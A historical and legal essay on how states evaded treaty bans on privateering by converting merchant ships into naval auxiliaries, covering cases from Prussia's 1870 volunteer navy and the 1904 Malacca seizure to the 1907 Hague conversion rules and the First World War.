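# Treaty limits on private military actors and the power of states to make them official

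## What the treaties restrict and how a state can change a private actor's status

Some international rules restrict military activity because private people carry it out, and a state can sometimes avoid such a rule by giving those people an official position. In 1856, Prussia agreed to stop using privateers, which were privately owned ships licensed to capture enemy shipping for profit. In July 1870, at war with France and short of warships, the King of Prussia invited German shipowners to place their vessels in the navy until the war ended, with crews in naval uniform. The French government called the plan a disguised evasion of Prussia's promise, but British government lawyers thought it differed in substance from privateering.

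Prussia was attempting redesignation, which is a state's act of changing a private actor's legal standing so that the actor counts as state-run or state-authorised. Redesignation matters when a rule is status-based, meaning it applies because of who acts. Rules on privateers and mercenaries are status-based, and a rule on hackers for hire could be too. So could a treaty that barred private companies from training certain AI systems, and a government might respond to it by taking the companies over. A conduct-based rule applies because of what someone does, regardless of who does it, so it is much harder to escape through redesignation.

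### How privateering worked

Privateering developed from the fifteenth century onwards. A privateer differed from a pirate in holding a state licence, called a letter of marque. The United States last issued these licences in the War of 1812 against Britain, and its legislation from that war shows how the whole system worked. Congress's declaration of war empowered the President to grant letters of marque. Eight days later, Congress set the terms in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods* (1812).

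An applicant described the ship, its armament, its owners and its intended crew in writing. The owners and the commander gave a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men, with at least two guarantors who had no stake in the vessel. The bond required everyone aboard to observe American laws and treaties and the President's instructions, and to pay for any damage they caused by violating them. The President could revoke the licence at will.

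Captors had to bring a captured ship, called a prize, into an American or friendly port before they opened the cargo. Capture alone did not make them its owners, and a court in the port decided whether the capture was lawful. The captors argued that a state of war existed, that their letter of marque was genuine and that the prize belonged to the enemy. If the court agreed, it condemned the ship and cargo, and under *An Act in addition to the act concerning letters of marque* (1813) a federal marshal sold them at public auction within sixty days. If the court found no just cause for the capture, it could order the property returned. If the captors had lacked even probable cause, it could also award damages, for which the privateer's owners and commander were liable, as was the privateer itself.

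Owners and crew split the proceeds by written agreement or, if they had none, half and half. Two per cent of the net prize money went to a fund for the wounded and for the widows and orphans of the dead. Privateering was a bad investment for most, and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin compared it to a lottery. Stephen Bainbridge, in *The Law and Economics of An Act to Encourage Privateering Associations* (2025), puts the cost of fitting out a dedicated privateer at around $40,000 and reports an estimate that 73% of the privateers commissioned in 1812 made no profit. The most successful of them, the *Surprize*, took 37 vessels.

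The captains of these private ships took the risk and the profit, but the government set limits and watched them closely. Congress required each commander to keep a daily journal and hand it to customs on reaching an American port. Customs officers then counted the men and guns, and the ship could not sail again without their certificate. Naval courts martial could try offences aboard, as they would on a public warship. *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers*, an essay first published in *The Independent Review*, therefore describes privateering as contracting out security rather than fully privatising it.

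### How a treaty reaches a shipowner

A treaty is an agreement between states, and a shipowner is not a party to it. The Congress of Paris, which ended the Crimean War, announced in its *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* (1856) that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The closing clause of the text, usually called the Declaration of Paris, binds only the powers that had joined or would join, and only in their dealings with one another. The declaration contains no penalty for a sailor who goes privateering anyway, but it led governments to stop issuing privateering licences.

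A treaty can go further only if a state forbids, licenses or punishes something under its own law. The American bond of 1812 passed treaty duties on through a licence, since a privateer's owners could lose money if the crew ignored a treaty of the United States. France used punishment under its naval instructions of 1912, which directed officers who caught a privateer commissioned by a signatory of the Declaration to hold the crew as criminal detainees, not prisoners of war, and hand them over for prosecution under French piracy law.

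The treaties depend on each government to keep its promise to restrain private actors. But that government also writes much of the law that determines who is private, which gives it an opportunity to redesignate them. International law has traditionally let each state decide which forces make up its army and navy, including whether they consist of conscripts, volunteers or foreigners.

### Two ways to redesignate, three kinds of rule

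A state can redesignate an actor by incorporation or by authorisation. Incorporation makes the actor part of the state's own forces or organs: the ship joins the navy list, or the fighter enlists. Authorisation works by licence or contract and leaves the actor a private body, as the letter of marque did. The two have quite different effects on different rules. Suppose that the drafters of a treaty want to deal with the capture of merchant ships, and consider three sentences they might write (all invented):

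- *No Party shall commission a private vessel to capture merchant ships.*
- *Any private person who captures a merchant ship commits an offence, which each Party shall punish.*
- *No vessel, public or private, shall capture a merchant ship.*

The sentence about commissioning bans states from licensing private force. A state therefore cannot avoid the ban by authorising a private vessel, but it can by incorporating the vessel into its navy. The state is then commissioning a public ship, and the sentence does not apply. The Declaration of Paris is a ban of this kind in practice, which is why the Prussian plan of 1870 relied on naval uniforms and not on letters of marque.

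The sentence about private persons penalises a defined class of people. Incorporation also takes a captain outside this rule, because a naval officer does not belong to that class. The effect of authorisation depends on the wording. Under the wording above, a licensed captain is still a private person and still commits the offence. If the sentence instead covered "any person acting without the authority of a state", a licence would be a complete defence.

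The law of land warfare once gave irregular fighters the protections due to soldiers only if their government had authorised them. In the Franco-German war of 1870, German forces demanded a French government authorisation from each irregular they captured and shot those who had none. The document would have saved these men even if they had fought in exactly the same way. The Hague Regulations, the code of land warfare that states adopted in 1899 and revised in 1907, dropped this requirement. They instead required irregulars to fight under a responsible commander, wear a fixed emblem visible at a distance, carry arms openly and keep to the laws of war. Captors could see for themselves whether irregulars met most of these conditions, which a government could not satisfy just by signing a document.

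The remaining sentence restricts conduct, since it applies to any vessel, "public or private". A state that wants to keep capturing merchant ships cannot avoid the restriction by enrolling or licensing the captain. It has to stop, break the treaty, or argue that the captured ship was not really a merchant ship.

Treaty-makers did write such rules, though rarely. Michael J. Crawford, of the U.S. Naval History and Heritage Command, traces one to a model treaty that Thomas Jefferson drafted in 1784. It allowed unarmed merchant vessels to pass "free and unmolested" in wartime, which protected them from national warships as well as private ones. Each side would also agree not to "grant or issue any commission to any private armed vessels" to attack that trade. American envoys offered the text to European states, but only Prussia accepted it, in a 1785 treaty. The next American treaty to protect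 private property at sea was with Italy, in 1871.

According to Crawford, the United States stayed out of the 1856 Declaration of Paris because it abolished privateering without also ending the capture of private property by navies. Other powers preferred this narrower rule. A state with a strong fleet could renounce privateers and go on taking merchant ships with its own cruisers, so it probably gave up little by agreeing. If that is right, the Declaration restricted who could capture private property, rather than the capture itself, partly because states would not otherwise have agreed to it. The same may be true of other status-based rules.

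### When private status stops tracking the purpose

Lawmakers often cannot write a rule's purpose directly into its text, so they use a proxy, a feature that is easier to identify. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on rules for new technologies, uses this idea to explain a common kind of legal failure, in which a proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose and the rule becomes useless or harmful. It illustrates the idea with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. "Vehicle" is presumably a proxy, perhaps for noise, fumes or danger to pedestrians. If the ban is meant to prevent loud music, it is under-inclusive, because it misses loudspeakers that are not in cars. If it is meant to prevent diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because it keeps out vehicles that emit none. Some mismatch is tolerable. A speed limit of 55 is a crude proxy for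 safe driving, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it.

The same article describes an American copyright case that closely resembles redesignation. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to put royalties on digital recording equipment, but defined "digital musical recording" to exclude computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the device because it copied music only from a hard drive. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could now avoid the Act by passing music through a computer first, which changed the legal description of the source while people went on copying music as before.

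The rules on privateers use private status as a proxy, and whether it works depends on the rules' purpose. Crawford shows that Americans opposed privateering for several reasons, which do not all support a rule limited to private ships. In a 1782 essay, Benjamin Franklin regretted the ruin of honest traders and their families. Private status is a poor proxy for that harm, since a merchant loses as much when a navy frigate takes his ship. In 1820 a Massachusetts peace society acknowledged to the U.S. Congress that consistency would require immunity from public warships as well, but it asked only for an end to privateering, which it thought the greater evil.

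Others objected to privateering as violence for private gain, a motive also present in navies. Secretary of State William Marcy pointed out in 1856 that navies, too, shared prize money among their crews. The United States paid its own sailors prize money until 1899.

Franklin also complained that privateering taught its crews drunkenness and robbery, then turned them loose as highwaymen when peace came. If the purpose of restricting privateers is to keep armed men under discipline, private status is a fairly good proxy for poor discipline, and putting the crew under naval officers partly meets the concern. Incorporating the crew into the navy is then closer to compliance than to evasion. The French and British positions of 1870 could therefore both be right, because each could fit a different purpose of the restriction.

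A state cannot evade a conduct-based rule by changing an actor's status, but these rules also rely on proxies, and a state can get around one that describes the conduct poorly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade its parties to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path and came down on its target before completing a circuit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* adopts the reading that an object is not "in orbit" until it has completed a circuit, and on that reading the weapon was lawful. It could also approach the United States outside the coverage of American early-warning radar. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to an explicit ban on fractional orbital missiles.

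### What to ask of each case

Because a rule may serve several purposes, three narrower questions are more useful for examining the historical cases than the broad question of whether the state evaded the rule.

One question is whether captures, fighting or intrusions stopped after the redesignation, whoever carried them out. But the disappearance of a practice is weak evidence that a treaty ended it. The United States, for example, commissioned no privateers after the War of 1812, although it never joined the Declaration of Paris.

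Another question is whether the state has more control over the activity than it had before. A state could already revoke a privateer's licence, inspect the ship and court-martial the crew, so a new flag or an entry in a register adds little control by itself. It matters more who appoints the commander, gives the orders and punishes disobedience.

The last question is whether injured parties gained a state to hold responsible. In 1812, a neutral merchant whose ship an American privateer had wrongly seized could sue the captain, the owners and their vessel in an American court. A $5,000 bond secured the claim, about an eighth of the cost of fitting out the privateer. The statute did not provide for the Treasury to cover any shortfall. The government's own responsibility depends on attribution, the legal finding that an act counts as the act of a state. Incorporation usually makes that finding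 easier to reach.

The answers can differ within a single case. If a shipping company's liners join the navy, they may capture as many merchant ships as any privateer, but under much tighter command and with a government clearly responsible for each mistake. A merchant who wanted the rule to protect his cargo would say it had failed, while a neutral government that mainly wanted someone to claim compensation from might be fairly satisfied.

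## How merchant ships became naval auxiliaries after privateering was banned, 1856 to 1904

### The bargain behind the Declaration of Paris

The Declaration of Paris grew out of a temporary wartime arrangement. In 1854, as they went to war with Russia, Britain and France agreed not to seize enemy goods on neutral ships or neutral goods on enemy ships, and the belligerents announced that they would issue no letters of marque. The peacemakers of 1856 confirmed these rules, as lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856* explains, and added one on blockades. Their text has four points:

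- Privateering is abolished.
- A neutral flag protects enemy goods on board, except contraband (war supplies on their way to an enemy).
- Neutral goods on an enemy ship are safe from capture, again except contraband.
- A blockade is binding only if the blockading state keeps enough force there to really prevent access to the coast.

According to the chapter *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, Austria, France, Great Britain, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and Turkey were the first to adopt the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering. Nearly all other states followed.

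Jan Martin Lemnitzer's *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) calls the Declaration a package deal. Britain gave up some of the wide powers over neutral trade in wartime that it had claimed for centuries. In return, it got rid of privateers, which were central to American plans for any war with Britain. Scott Wagner's student essay on privateering and the Spanish-American War quotes the British legal adviser J. D. Harding, who told Queen Victoria that abolition would be "of peculiar value to Great Britain" if it had to fight the United States. British merchants also wanted abolition, and the Liverpool Chamber of Commerce had called for it in March 1854.

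The American government had the same war in mind. Its navy was far weaker than the largest European ones, and it regarded privateers as its only hope against them. In July 1856 Secretary of State Marcy proposed that navies should also stop capturing private property, but not all the powers accepted, so the United States did not join the ban. In a later chapter of the same title, Lemnitzer argues that the new rules were meant to isolate the Americans and then force them to give up privateering. Spain did not join either, because it wanted to be able to respond to American privateers in the Caribbean with its own.

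Since the Declaration bound only its parties, both countries could lawfully go on licensing privateers, but this was of limited use because privateers lived by selling their prizes and needed ports where they could do so. Five days after the American Civil War began at Fort Sumter in 1861, the Confederate president started taking applications for letters of marque. The European powers then banned the sale of prizes in their ports. Wagner writes that Confederate privateers kept almost entirely to home waters and had largely disappeared by 1862. Lemnitzer thinks the Declaration ended privateering by closing most of the world's ports to it. The Confederate case is not a clean test of this explanation, because the Northern navy was also blockading Confederate ports.

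Raiding by the Confederate government's own ships went much better. The *Alabama*, one of eighteen ships the Confederacy ordered from abroad, took 64 prizes worth up to six million dollars before a Northern warship sank it in 1864 (Elleman and Paine, *Commerce Raiding*, 2013). More than half of the American merchant fleet moved permanently to foreign flags during the war. States continued to capture merchant ships after 1856, and the practice still appealed to countries with weak navies. Some French naval thinkers later argued that such raids would let a weaker fleet do disproportionate damage to a stronger one. Raiding required fast ships, and passenger and mail lines owned many of them.

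### Prussia's volunteer navy of 1870

Prussia had signed the Declaration, so it could not license privateers against France in 1870. Its navy was small, though it had some modern ironclads, and the French navy was then challenging Britain's. On 24 July the King decreed the creation of a volunteer navy. Higgins (1909) sets out the terms in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*.

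The appeal went to all German sailors and shipowners. A ship that joined would come under naval discipline and fly the war flag of the Prussian-led North German Confederation. Its officers and crew would join the Confederation's navy for the rest of the war, wear naval uniform with marks of rank, swear to the articles of war (the navy's disciplinary code) and qualify for pensions like regular sailors. Officers would receive naval commissions, and those who distinguished themselves could expect permanent ones. The government also offered large premiums for destroying enemy ships. Lemnitzer (2014), in *'Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration'*, puts these at 15,000 to 50,000 thalers, depending on the size of the ship sunk.

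After France protested, the British government's Law Officers advised that the scheme differed in substance from privateering. Higgins reports their conclusion but not their reasoning, so it is worth comparing the Prussian terms one by one with those of the American privateers of 1812.

Privateers and the Prussian ships differed less in discipline than one might expect, since naval courts martial could already try American privateersmen. The Prussian uniform and flag would have shown enemies and neutrals which government to hold responsible, but would not have given that government more control over the crew.

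The commissions matter more because they would have given Prussian volunteer officers naval rank, which a privateer's captain did not have. Their superiors could presumably have ordered them to a particular station or kept them in port. Higgins does not say whether the owners or the navy would have picked the officers, but an owner who could install his own captain would have kept a good deal of influence.

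The pensions shifted a cost to the state. The American fund for wounded privateersmen had depended on prize money, but the Prussian volunteers would have had the same right to a pension as regular sailors, whatever their ship achieved.

The premiums paid volunteers by results, much as prize money did, but the volunteers would have earned them by destroying ships, whereas a privateer needed to bring the ship and cargo home intact. Prussia had also announced that it would not capture private property at sea. While that promise stood, the volunteers could probably have earned premiums only by attacking French warships, and few privateers would have gone to sea on those terms. This is perhaps the best argument for the Law Officers' opinion, though it does not depend on uniforms or commissions. If Prussia withdrew its promise, the same ships and crews could start hunting merchant ships, and the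 French complaint would become much stronger.

Prussia withdrew its offer to spare private property. According to Higgins, it did so because France refused to do the same, and it abandoned the volunteer navy along with the offer. This is a rather puzzling explanation of why the scheme failed, since French merchant ships were now open to attack, which ought to have made a volunteer fleet more attractive. Higgins may mean only that Prussia gave up both ideas at the same time.

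Lemnitzer's history helps explain the original promise. He argues that Prussia and Austria had hoped to use the wars of the 1860s to set a precedent for reforming maritime law in favour of second-rate naval powers like themselves. France instead waged a worldwide naval war on German trade. The resulting disputes escalated into the first serious challenge to the Declaration by a great power, which Lemnitzer traces through the letters of Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister. A government ready to challenge the Declaration openly had less need of a scheme that complied with it. This may be why the volunteer navy failed, but that is only an inference. Shipowners may also have thought 50,000 thalers too little for taking on an ironclad with a merchant steamer. Higgins does not say whether any volunteered.

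### Arranging the conversion in peacetime

Prussia had asked for ships after the war started. Eight years later Russia also sought ships in a hurry, then turned the effort into a standing arrangement. In early 1878 the Russian army had beaten Turkey and stood outside Constantinople, and Britain sent a naval squadron that the Russian navy could not match. *Passagierdampfer als Hilfskreuzer* (Kludas, 1995), a short history of liners as auxiliary cruisers, reports that the Russian navy minister then wanted fast steamers to raid British trade around the world. At his request, a merchant shipping society appealed to the public for money and raised three million roubles in two months.

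On 24 May a delegation that included the ships' future commanders left for Germany. It bought guns and ammunition from Krupp on 2 June, and on 6 June it signed a contract with the Hamburg-America Line for three passenger steamers of about 3,100 tons each. The company agreed to deliver them fully equipped within ten days, and they entered service at Kronstadt in June. A congress in Berlin settled the crisis before they had to fight. On 1 August they switched to the society's civilian flag. The society, which renamed itself the Russian Volunteer Fleet in 1879, began a regular service between Odessa and Vladivostok.

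According to Higgins, the captain and at least one other officer on each of these ships held the Tsar's commission, and the crews trained for warship duties. The ships flew the merchant flag and usually carried ordinary traffic, though the government also used many of them as transports. It paid the fleet a subsidy of up to 600,000 roubles a year from 1883 and reorganised it in 1886 as a semi-military state body. By then, little about the fleet seems to have been private apart from its flag and its customers.

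Thomas Ismay, who ran the White Star Line in Liverpool, saw an opportunity for British shipowners in this, and Kludas credits him with persuading the Admiralty to pay for something similar. Under agreements of 1887, Cunard, White Star, P&O and other lines received an annual subsidy. In return they promised to sell or charter certain fast ships to the government at short notice and at a fixed price, and to build new ones to plans the Admiralty had approved. Half of each crew had to come from the Royal Naval Reserve. The Admiralty could also install fittings in advance to speed up conversion.

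White Star's *Teutonic*, which could make more than 20 knots, appeared at the naval review of August 1889 as an auxiliary cruiser, a week after entering service. Ismay showed the German emperor around it. By the early 1890s France, Italy, Japan, Austria-Hungary, Spain and the United States had signed subsidy agreements of their own, the American ones dating from 1892. In France, naval officers commanded some of the mail steamers even in peacetime, and the ships were to join the regular navy as soon as war broke out. Germany seems to have paid no subsidy, but its navy agreed with the shipping lines on gun foundations, ammunition storage and a minimum number of navy-trained men aboard.

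None of these contracts authorised a shipping company to capture anything. They only prepared for the navy to take over the company's liners in wartime, and the Declaration of Paris did not cover such preparations. Until then, the liners remained private ships. Paying for them gave a government more control than letters of marque had, because it could influence how the ships were designed and who crewed them years ahead. But it had to pay every year for ships it might never use, whereas privateers had largely financed themselves.

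### Spain and the United States in 1898

Neither the United States nor Spain had joined the Declaration, so both could lawfully have used privateers in the war of 1898. On the day it announced the blockade of Cuba, the American government told foreign powers that it would not use them, and it undertook to follow the Declaration's rules throughout the war. Spain reserved the right to issue letters of marque but never used it. The Spanish foreign minister had his ambassadors explain in confidence that Spain would not issue any unless the neutral powers failed to stay strictly neutral. Wagner reads this as a threat aimed mainly at Britain, which depended on American wheat and cotton.

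Wagner attributes the absence of privateers to diplomacy and strategy. Both governments wanted European goodwill, and Europeans disliked privateering. The American navy was also by far the stronger of the two and was trying to become a modern professional force, so it neither needed nor wanted privateers.

In the Spanish-American War of 1898, both navies acquired ships from passenger lines. Spain bought two fast steamers from the Hamburg-America Line, but the war ended before they reached the fighting. The United States took on four transatlantic liners, the *St. Louis*, *St. Paul*, *Harvard* and *Yale*, and put naval officers in command. These ships searched for the Spanish fleet, landed troops, cut telegraph cables and captured several Spanish vessels. Kludas writes that auxiliary cruisers did not have to fire on the enemy in this war, but this seems to conflict with Wagner's account of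 the *St. Louis* driving off a Spanish gunboat.

Wagner says that the liners kept their regular civilian crews, who received prize money for the captures, and he finds this "eerily similar" to privateering. A Spanish artillery captain who watched the war had no doubt that it was privateering. But Wagner also quotes Captain Goodrich of the *St. Louis*, who said after the war that his ship was the only one of the four that "did not adopt navy enlistments, and routine". If Goodrich was right, the other three crews joined the navy, much as Prussia had planned in 1870, and only the *St. Louis* fought with civilians.

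The prize money does not prove that the *St. Louis* was a privateer, because regular American sailors received it too. But the ship belonged to a company and sailed with the company's crew, who had a financial stake in what they captured. Its naval captain was the main difference between it and a privateer. The United States broke no treaty by using such a ship, and it could say it had kept its promise to respect the Declaration because it had put a naval officer in charge and issued no letters of marque.

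### The Peterburg and the Smolensk

Russia went to war with Japan in February 1904 and used seven auxiliary cruisers. Five were liners it had just bought in Germany, and the other two, the *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk*, came from the Volunteer Fleet. These two were in the Black Sea, and the only way out was through the Turkish Straits (the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles). The treaties of Paris, London and Berlin closed the Straits to warships, but merchant ships could pass.

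The two ships went through on 4 and 6 July under the merchant flag and kept it flying in the Suez Canal. The *Peterburg*, at least, hired a pilot as a commercial vessel for the Red Sea. There, according to Kludas, the ships mounted guns they had carried below deck. They hoisted the naval flag and began stopping neutral ships. On 13 July the *Peterburg* seized the *Malacca*, a British P&O steamer. Two days later, as The Spectator (1904) reported, the *Smolensk* stopped a German mail steamer, the *Prinz Heinrich*, and confiscated all the mail for Japan.

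The *Malacca* was carrying about 4,000 tons of mixed cargo. Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Lords that 23 tons of it were munitions belonging to the British government and bound for its dockyards in Hong Kong and Singapore (Hansard, 1904). Kludas, writing much later, says the ship was carrying munitions to Japan, but Lansdowne's account is more detailed, and a British consul certified who owned the munitions. The Russians put the passengers and nearly all the crew ashore at Port Said and sent the ship on under the Russian flag with a prize crew. *The Case of the 'Malacca'*, published in the Spectator, called the affair "a very grave crisis".

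Britain based its protest mainly on the history of the *Peterburg* and secondarily on the ownership of the munitions. Lansdowne argued that if the *Peterburg* was a warship when it passed the Straits, it had broken the treaties, and that if it was a peaceful merchant ship, it was "intolerable" that it should turn into a warship within days and attack neutral trade.

One half of this argument is stronger than the other. The closure of the Straits was settled law, and guns hidden below deck are good evidence that the ship was already effectively a warship. But Russia could answer that the ship was a merchantman until it changed its flag. Lansdowne could cite no treaty against that answer, because none regulated where or how soon a merchant ship could become a warship. Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, more or less admitted this when he told the Commons that it was "entirely a new case" (Hansard,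 *Russian Seizures of British Ships*).

The affair also reversed the usual purpose of redesignation. In 1870, Prussia wanted its ships to count as public because the Declaration banned private raiders. Russia needed its ships to be private in the Straits, where the treaties kept warships out, and public in the Red Sea, where only a warship could lawfully make captures. Each status was plausible on its own, but Britain objected to a state choosing between them during a voyage.

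Russia gave way within two weeks. It promised to release the *Malacca* as soon as orders could reach the ship, which had already left Port Said and would not stop again until Algiers. The Russians freed it there on the night of 27 July. They released two more British steamers, the *Ardova* and the *Formosa*, the same day. Russia also ordered the Volunteer Fleet to stop making such captures and agreed to treat any made before the order arrived as if they had never happened. The shipowners' claims for compensation remained open, as Balfour told the Commons.

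Balfour described the arrangement over the *Malacca* as a compromise. Russia gave up its plans to take the ship to a Russian port and try it before a prize court, and Britain accepted a "purely formal" examination at Algiers. One member of Parliament worried that accepting any examination conceded Russia's right to make the capture. Balfour denied this but acknowledged that the two governments had not agreed on the general principle.

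The raiders' official status helped the owners of the captured ships, because the British government could complain directly to the Russian government, which controlled the raiders and could order them to stop. The owners did not have to rely on suing a captain and his backers, as in 1812. Complaining worked because Russia wanted to avoid a quarrel with Britain, and a weaker neutral might have waited longer for Russia to act.

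Official status did not improve a raider's conduct. Later that July, regular warships of Russia's Vladivostok squadron stopped another British steamer, the *Knight Commander*, took off its crew and sank it because they believed it carried contraband. Although nobody disputed that these were warships, Lansdowne called this by far the most serious of the outstanding cases, because in the British view no captain could destroy a neutral ship on his own authority, without a prize court. This rule concerned conduct, so Russia could not answer it by pointing to the ships' place in the navy. Russia instead claimed that a belligerent was entitled to sink neutral ships carrying contraband. The prize court at Vladivostok condemned the *Knight Commander* after the sinking.

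Russia's concession over the *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk* may not have lasted long. Balfour told the Commons that the two ships would no longer act as cruisers, but according to Kludas, Russia withdrew them to the Baltic and put them back into service in October as the *Dnepr* and the *Rion*. From the Baltic they could reach the open sea without passing the Turkish Straits, so the treaty objection no longer applied.

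To prevent a repetition, Turkey obtained an official Russian statement before it let other ships of the Volunteer Fleet through the Straits. The statement said that they would fly the merchant flag "during the whole voyage", carry no arms or munitions and not turn into cruisers. According to Hansard, Lansdowne told the Lords in August that it would be "almost grotesque" to treat the voyage as ending at the exit from the Straits. The Turkish terms covered only one fleet and one passage, so they did not settle where and for how long a merchant ship could become a warship. Because of the 1904 seizures, that question went onto the programme of the Hague Peace Conference of 1907.

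## The 1907 conditions for converting merchant ships and what they achieved

Delegates from forty-four countries met at The Hague in June 1907 for the Second Peace Conference, where they still remembered the *Peterburg*'s captures of 1904. The seventh of the thirteen conventions they produced deals with conversion, which means turning a merchant ship into a warship of the state whose flag it flies. Higgins suggested in his commentary that the convention's title should have referred to securing the Declaration of Paris's ban on privateering.

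Everyone at the conference accepted that a state could convert merchant ships into warships, and several navies already had contracts to do so. The delegates had difficulty defining when a converted ship gained the rights of a warship, especially the right to stop and search neutral vessels. Some also feared that privateers would return under the name of volunteer fleets.

### The six conditions

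The delegates agreed on six conditions, which stand in the first six articles of lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships, 1907* (1907). Each blocks a different abuse:

| Article | Condition | Abuse it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ship is under the "direct authority, immediate control, and responsibility" of the flag state | A government lends its flag to a shipowner, who runs the raid himself |
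| 2 | The ship bears the external marks of that state's warships | A raider stops neutral ships while looking like a trader |
| 3 | The commander is in state service, holds a proper commission and appears on the navy's list of officers | The owners put their own captain in charge under a licence |
| 4 | The crew is subject to military discipline | Crews plunder for themselves and answer to nobody |
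| 5 | The ship observes the laws and customs of war | A ship uses a warship's powers but ignores the limits on them |
| 6 | The state announces the conversion in its list of warships as soon as possible | A government waits until after a capture to decide whether the ship was public |

Only Articles 3 and 5 caused argument. Some delegates wanted the commander to carry his commission and papers proving the conversion, but the committee rejected this. A neutral captain stopped by a ship flying a naval flag therefore had no right under the Convention to see these documents. The Americans objected to Article 5 because their navy had bought and commissioned merchant ships in peacetime, and the article seemed to single such ships out. The French jurist Louis Renault replied that Article 5 matched the first article of the Hague Regulations on land warfare, which sets the conditions for irregular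 fighters.

An American privateer of 1812 would have come close to meeting some of these conditions, because it was bonded and its crew was subject to naval courts martial. It would have failed Articles 1 and 3, which most distinguish a converted ship from a privateer, because its owners ran the venture and its captain held a licence rather than a place on the navy's list of officers.

The *St. Louis*, which fought in 1898 with a naval captain and a civilian crew, is a closer case. Article 4 requires military discipline but not enlistment, so a government could probably have satisfied it by extending the naval code to the company's sailors.

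None of the conditions concerns money. A shipping line could still own the vessel, and the crew could still earn a share of what they captured. Britain had proposed defining a fighting ship as one "armed at the expense of the state", which would have kept private investors from paying for the guns, but the final text omitted this definition. Under the Convention, a ship is part of the navy if the state commands it, whoever owns it or profits from it. These conditions address the complaint that privateers were undisciplined much better than the complaint that they fought for gain.

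### When the Convention applies

Under Article 7, the rules apply only between parties, and "only if all the belligerents are Parties to the Convention". If even one small non-party state enters a war, the Convention therefore no longer binds any of the other belligerents in that war. The Declaration of Paris had no such clause, so its parties stayed bound to one another whoever else joined a war.

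The clause mattered because some states did not join the Convention. Higgins lists the United States, China, the Dominican Republic, Nicaragua and Uruguay as non-signatories, and Turkey signed with a general reservation. Britain deposited its ratification on 27 November 1909, according to the UK Treaty Series' *International Convention Relative to the Conversion of Merchant-Ships into War-Ships* (1910), and the Convention came into force sixty days later.

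### What the conference could not settle

Lord Reay, for Britain, wanted to begin by defining a warship. He proposed giving auxiliaries (colliers, repair ships, supply ships and transports) the same status as fighting ships, because a modern fleet needed both. Other delegates objected that this raised the separate question of neutral ships that help a belligerent, which was not on the programme. Reay withdrew the proposal and concentrated on fighting ships.

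His next proposal was that a ship could become a warship only before leaving one of its own country's ports, and could stop being one only after returning to such a port. He argued that since warships may search neutral vessels, neutrals are entitled to know which ships have that power. If any merchant ship could leave a neutral port and reappear as a cruiser, incidents would be constant. The United States and Japan agreed, provided that ports and waters under military occupation also counted. The Dutch also supported Britain.

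Germany, Russia and France defended conversion on the high seas. They pointed out that no existing rule forbade it. Many states could lawfully take over their citizens' property for war, and they could exercise that power over their own ships on the high seas, where no other state had jurisdiction. The three states also argued that a cruiser could put an officer and crew aboard a suitable captured enemy vessel and use it as a warship at once, so it should be able to do the same with a merchant ship of its own country. This argument was awkward for Britain, whose navy had sent captured ships into service from the open sea, though apparently never British merchantmen. Renault accepted that conversion must not happen in neutral ports or waters.

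Geography probably explains part of the disagreement. Britain had ports around the world where it could arm its liners, while Germany had few. Russian ships in the Black Sea could not leave as warships. This explanation fits France less well, since France had its own empire.

Count Tornielli of Italy proposed a compromise. A ship that left its home waters after war broke out could not change its character at sea or in another state's waters, but a ship that had already left could still convert at sea. His colleague Guido Fusinato thought it an abuse of neutral hospitality for a ship to use a port as a merchant ship and then convert as soon as it left.

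The proposal won by nine votes to seven. Britain, the United States, Belgium, Brazil, Italy, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden voted for it, and Germany, Austria-Hungary, Argentina, Chile, France, Russia and Serbia voted against. A majority of two could not bind the three great naval powers that wanted to keep the practice, so the preamble records only that the parties could not agree and that the rules do not affect the place of conversion.

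Converting a ship back into a merchant ship raised a similar problem. Neutral ports restricted the supplies and repairs a warship could obtain, and a raider could avoid these limits by becoming a merchant ship again just outside the harbour. Austria-Hungary proposed that a converted ship should remain a warship until the end of the war. After the delegates failed to agree on where conversion could happen, they left this question open as well.

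The main naval powers met again in London from December 1908 to February 1909. The states that claimed a right to convert merchant ships at sea would not accept any limit on it, and Britain would not recognise the right. The delegates came fairly close to agreeing on a rule against changing converted ships back to get supplies from neutrals, but thought it too difficult to settle this secondary point while the main one stayed open.

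The Institute of International Law's *Oxford Manual on Naval War, 1913* (1913) repeats the six conditions and adds rules to fill the gaps they left. It bars conversion on the high seas, forbids changing a converted warship back while hostilities last, and prohibits privateering. It makes one exception for people in unoccupied territory who arm vessels against an approaching enemy and have no time to convert them properly. The manual was a proposal by legal scholars and did not bind states.

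### Auxiliary cruisers in the First World War

The British government expected Germany to use the freedom it had kept. In March 1913 Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that several powers had reserved the right to convert steamers at sea and that a considerable number of foreign ships could probably be armed quickly. Around the same time, Lord Crewe asked fellow ministers whether such vessels were privateers and how Britain should treat them.

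The Admiralty responded by putting guns on British merchant ships for self-defence. Hurd's official history, *The Merchant Navy* (1921), covers German conversion and British defensive arming in the same chapter. In *The British Ambassador (Spring Rice) to the Secretary of State*, a diplomatic note of 1914, Britain assured Washington that its merchant ships carried guns only as a precaution against attack. These ships remained privately owned and kept their usual captains. The failure to settle whether merchant ships could be converted at sea had thus helped to increase the number of armed private ships, though they had no licence to make captures.

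When war came in August 1914, seven of the liners that Germany had earmarked for conversion were away from home. Four ended up in neutral internment. Three found German warships that could spare them guns:

- The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* met the cruiser *Karlsruhe* in the Atlantic and took on its armament at sea. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, places this conversion off the Bahamas.
- The *Cap Trafalgar* met the gunboat *Eber* off Brazil.
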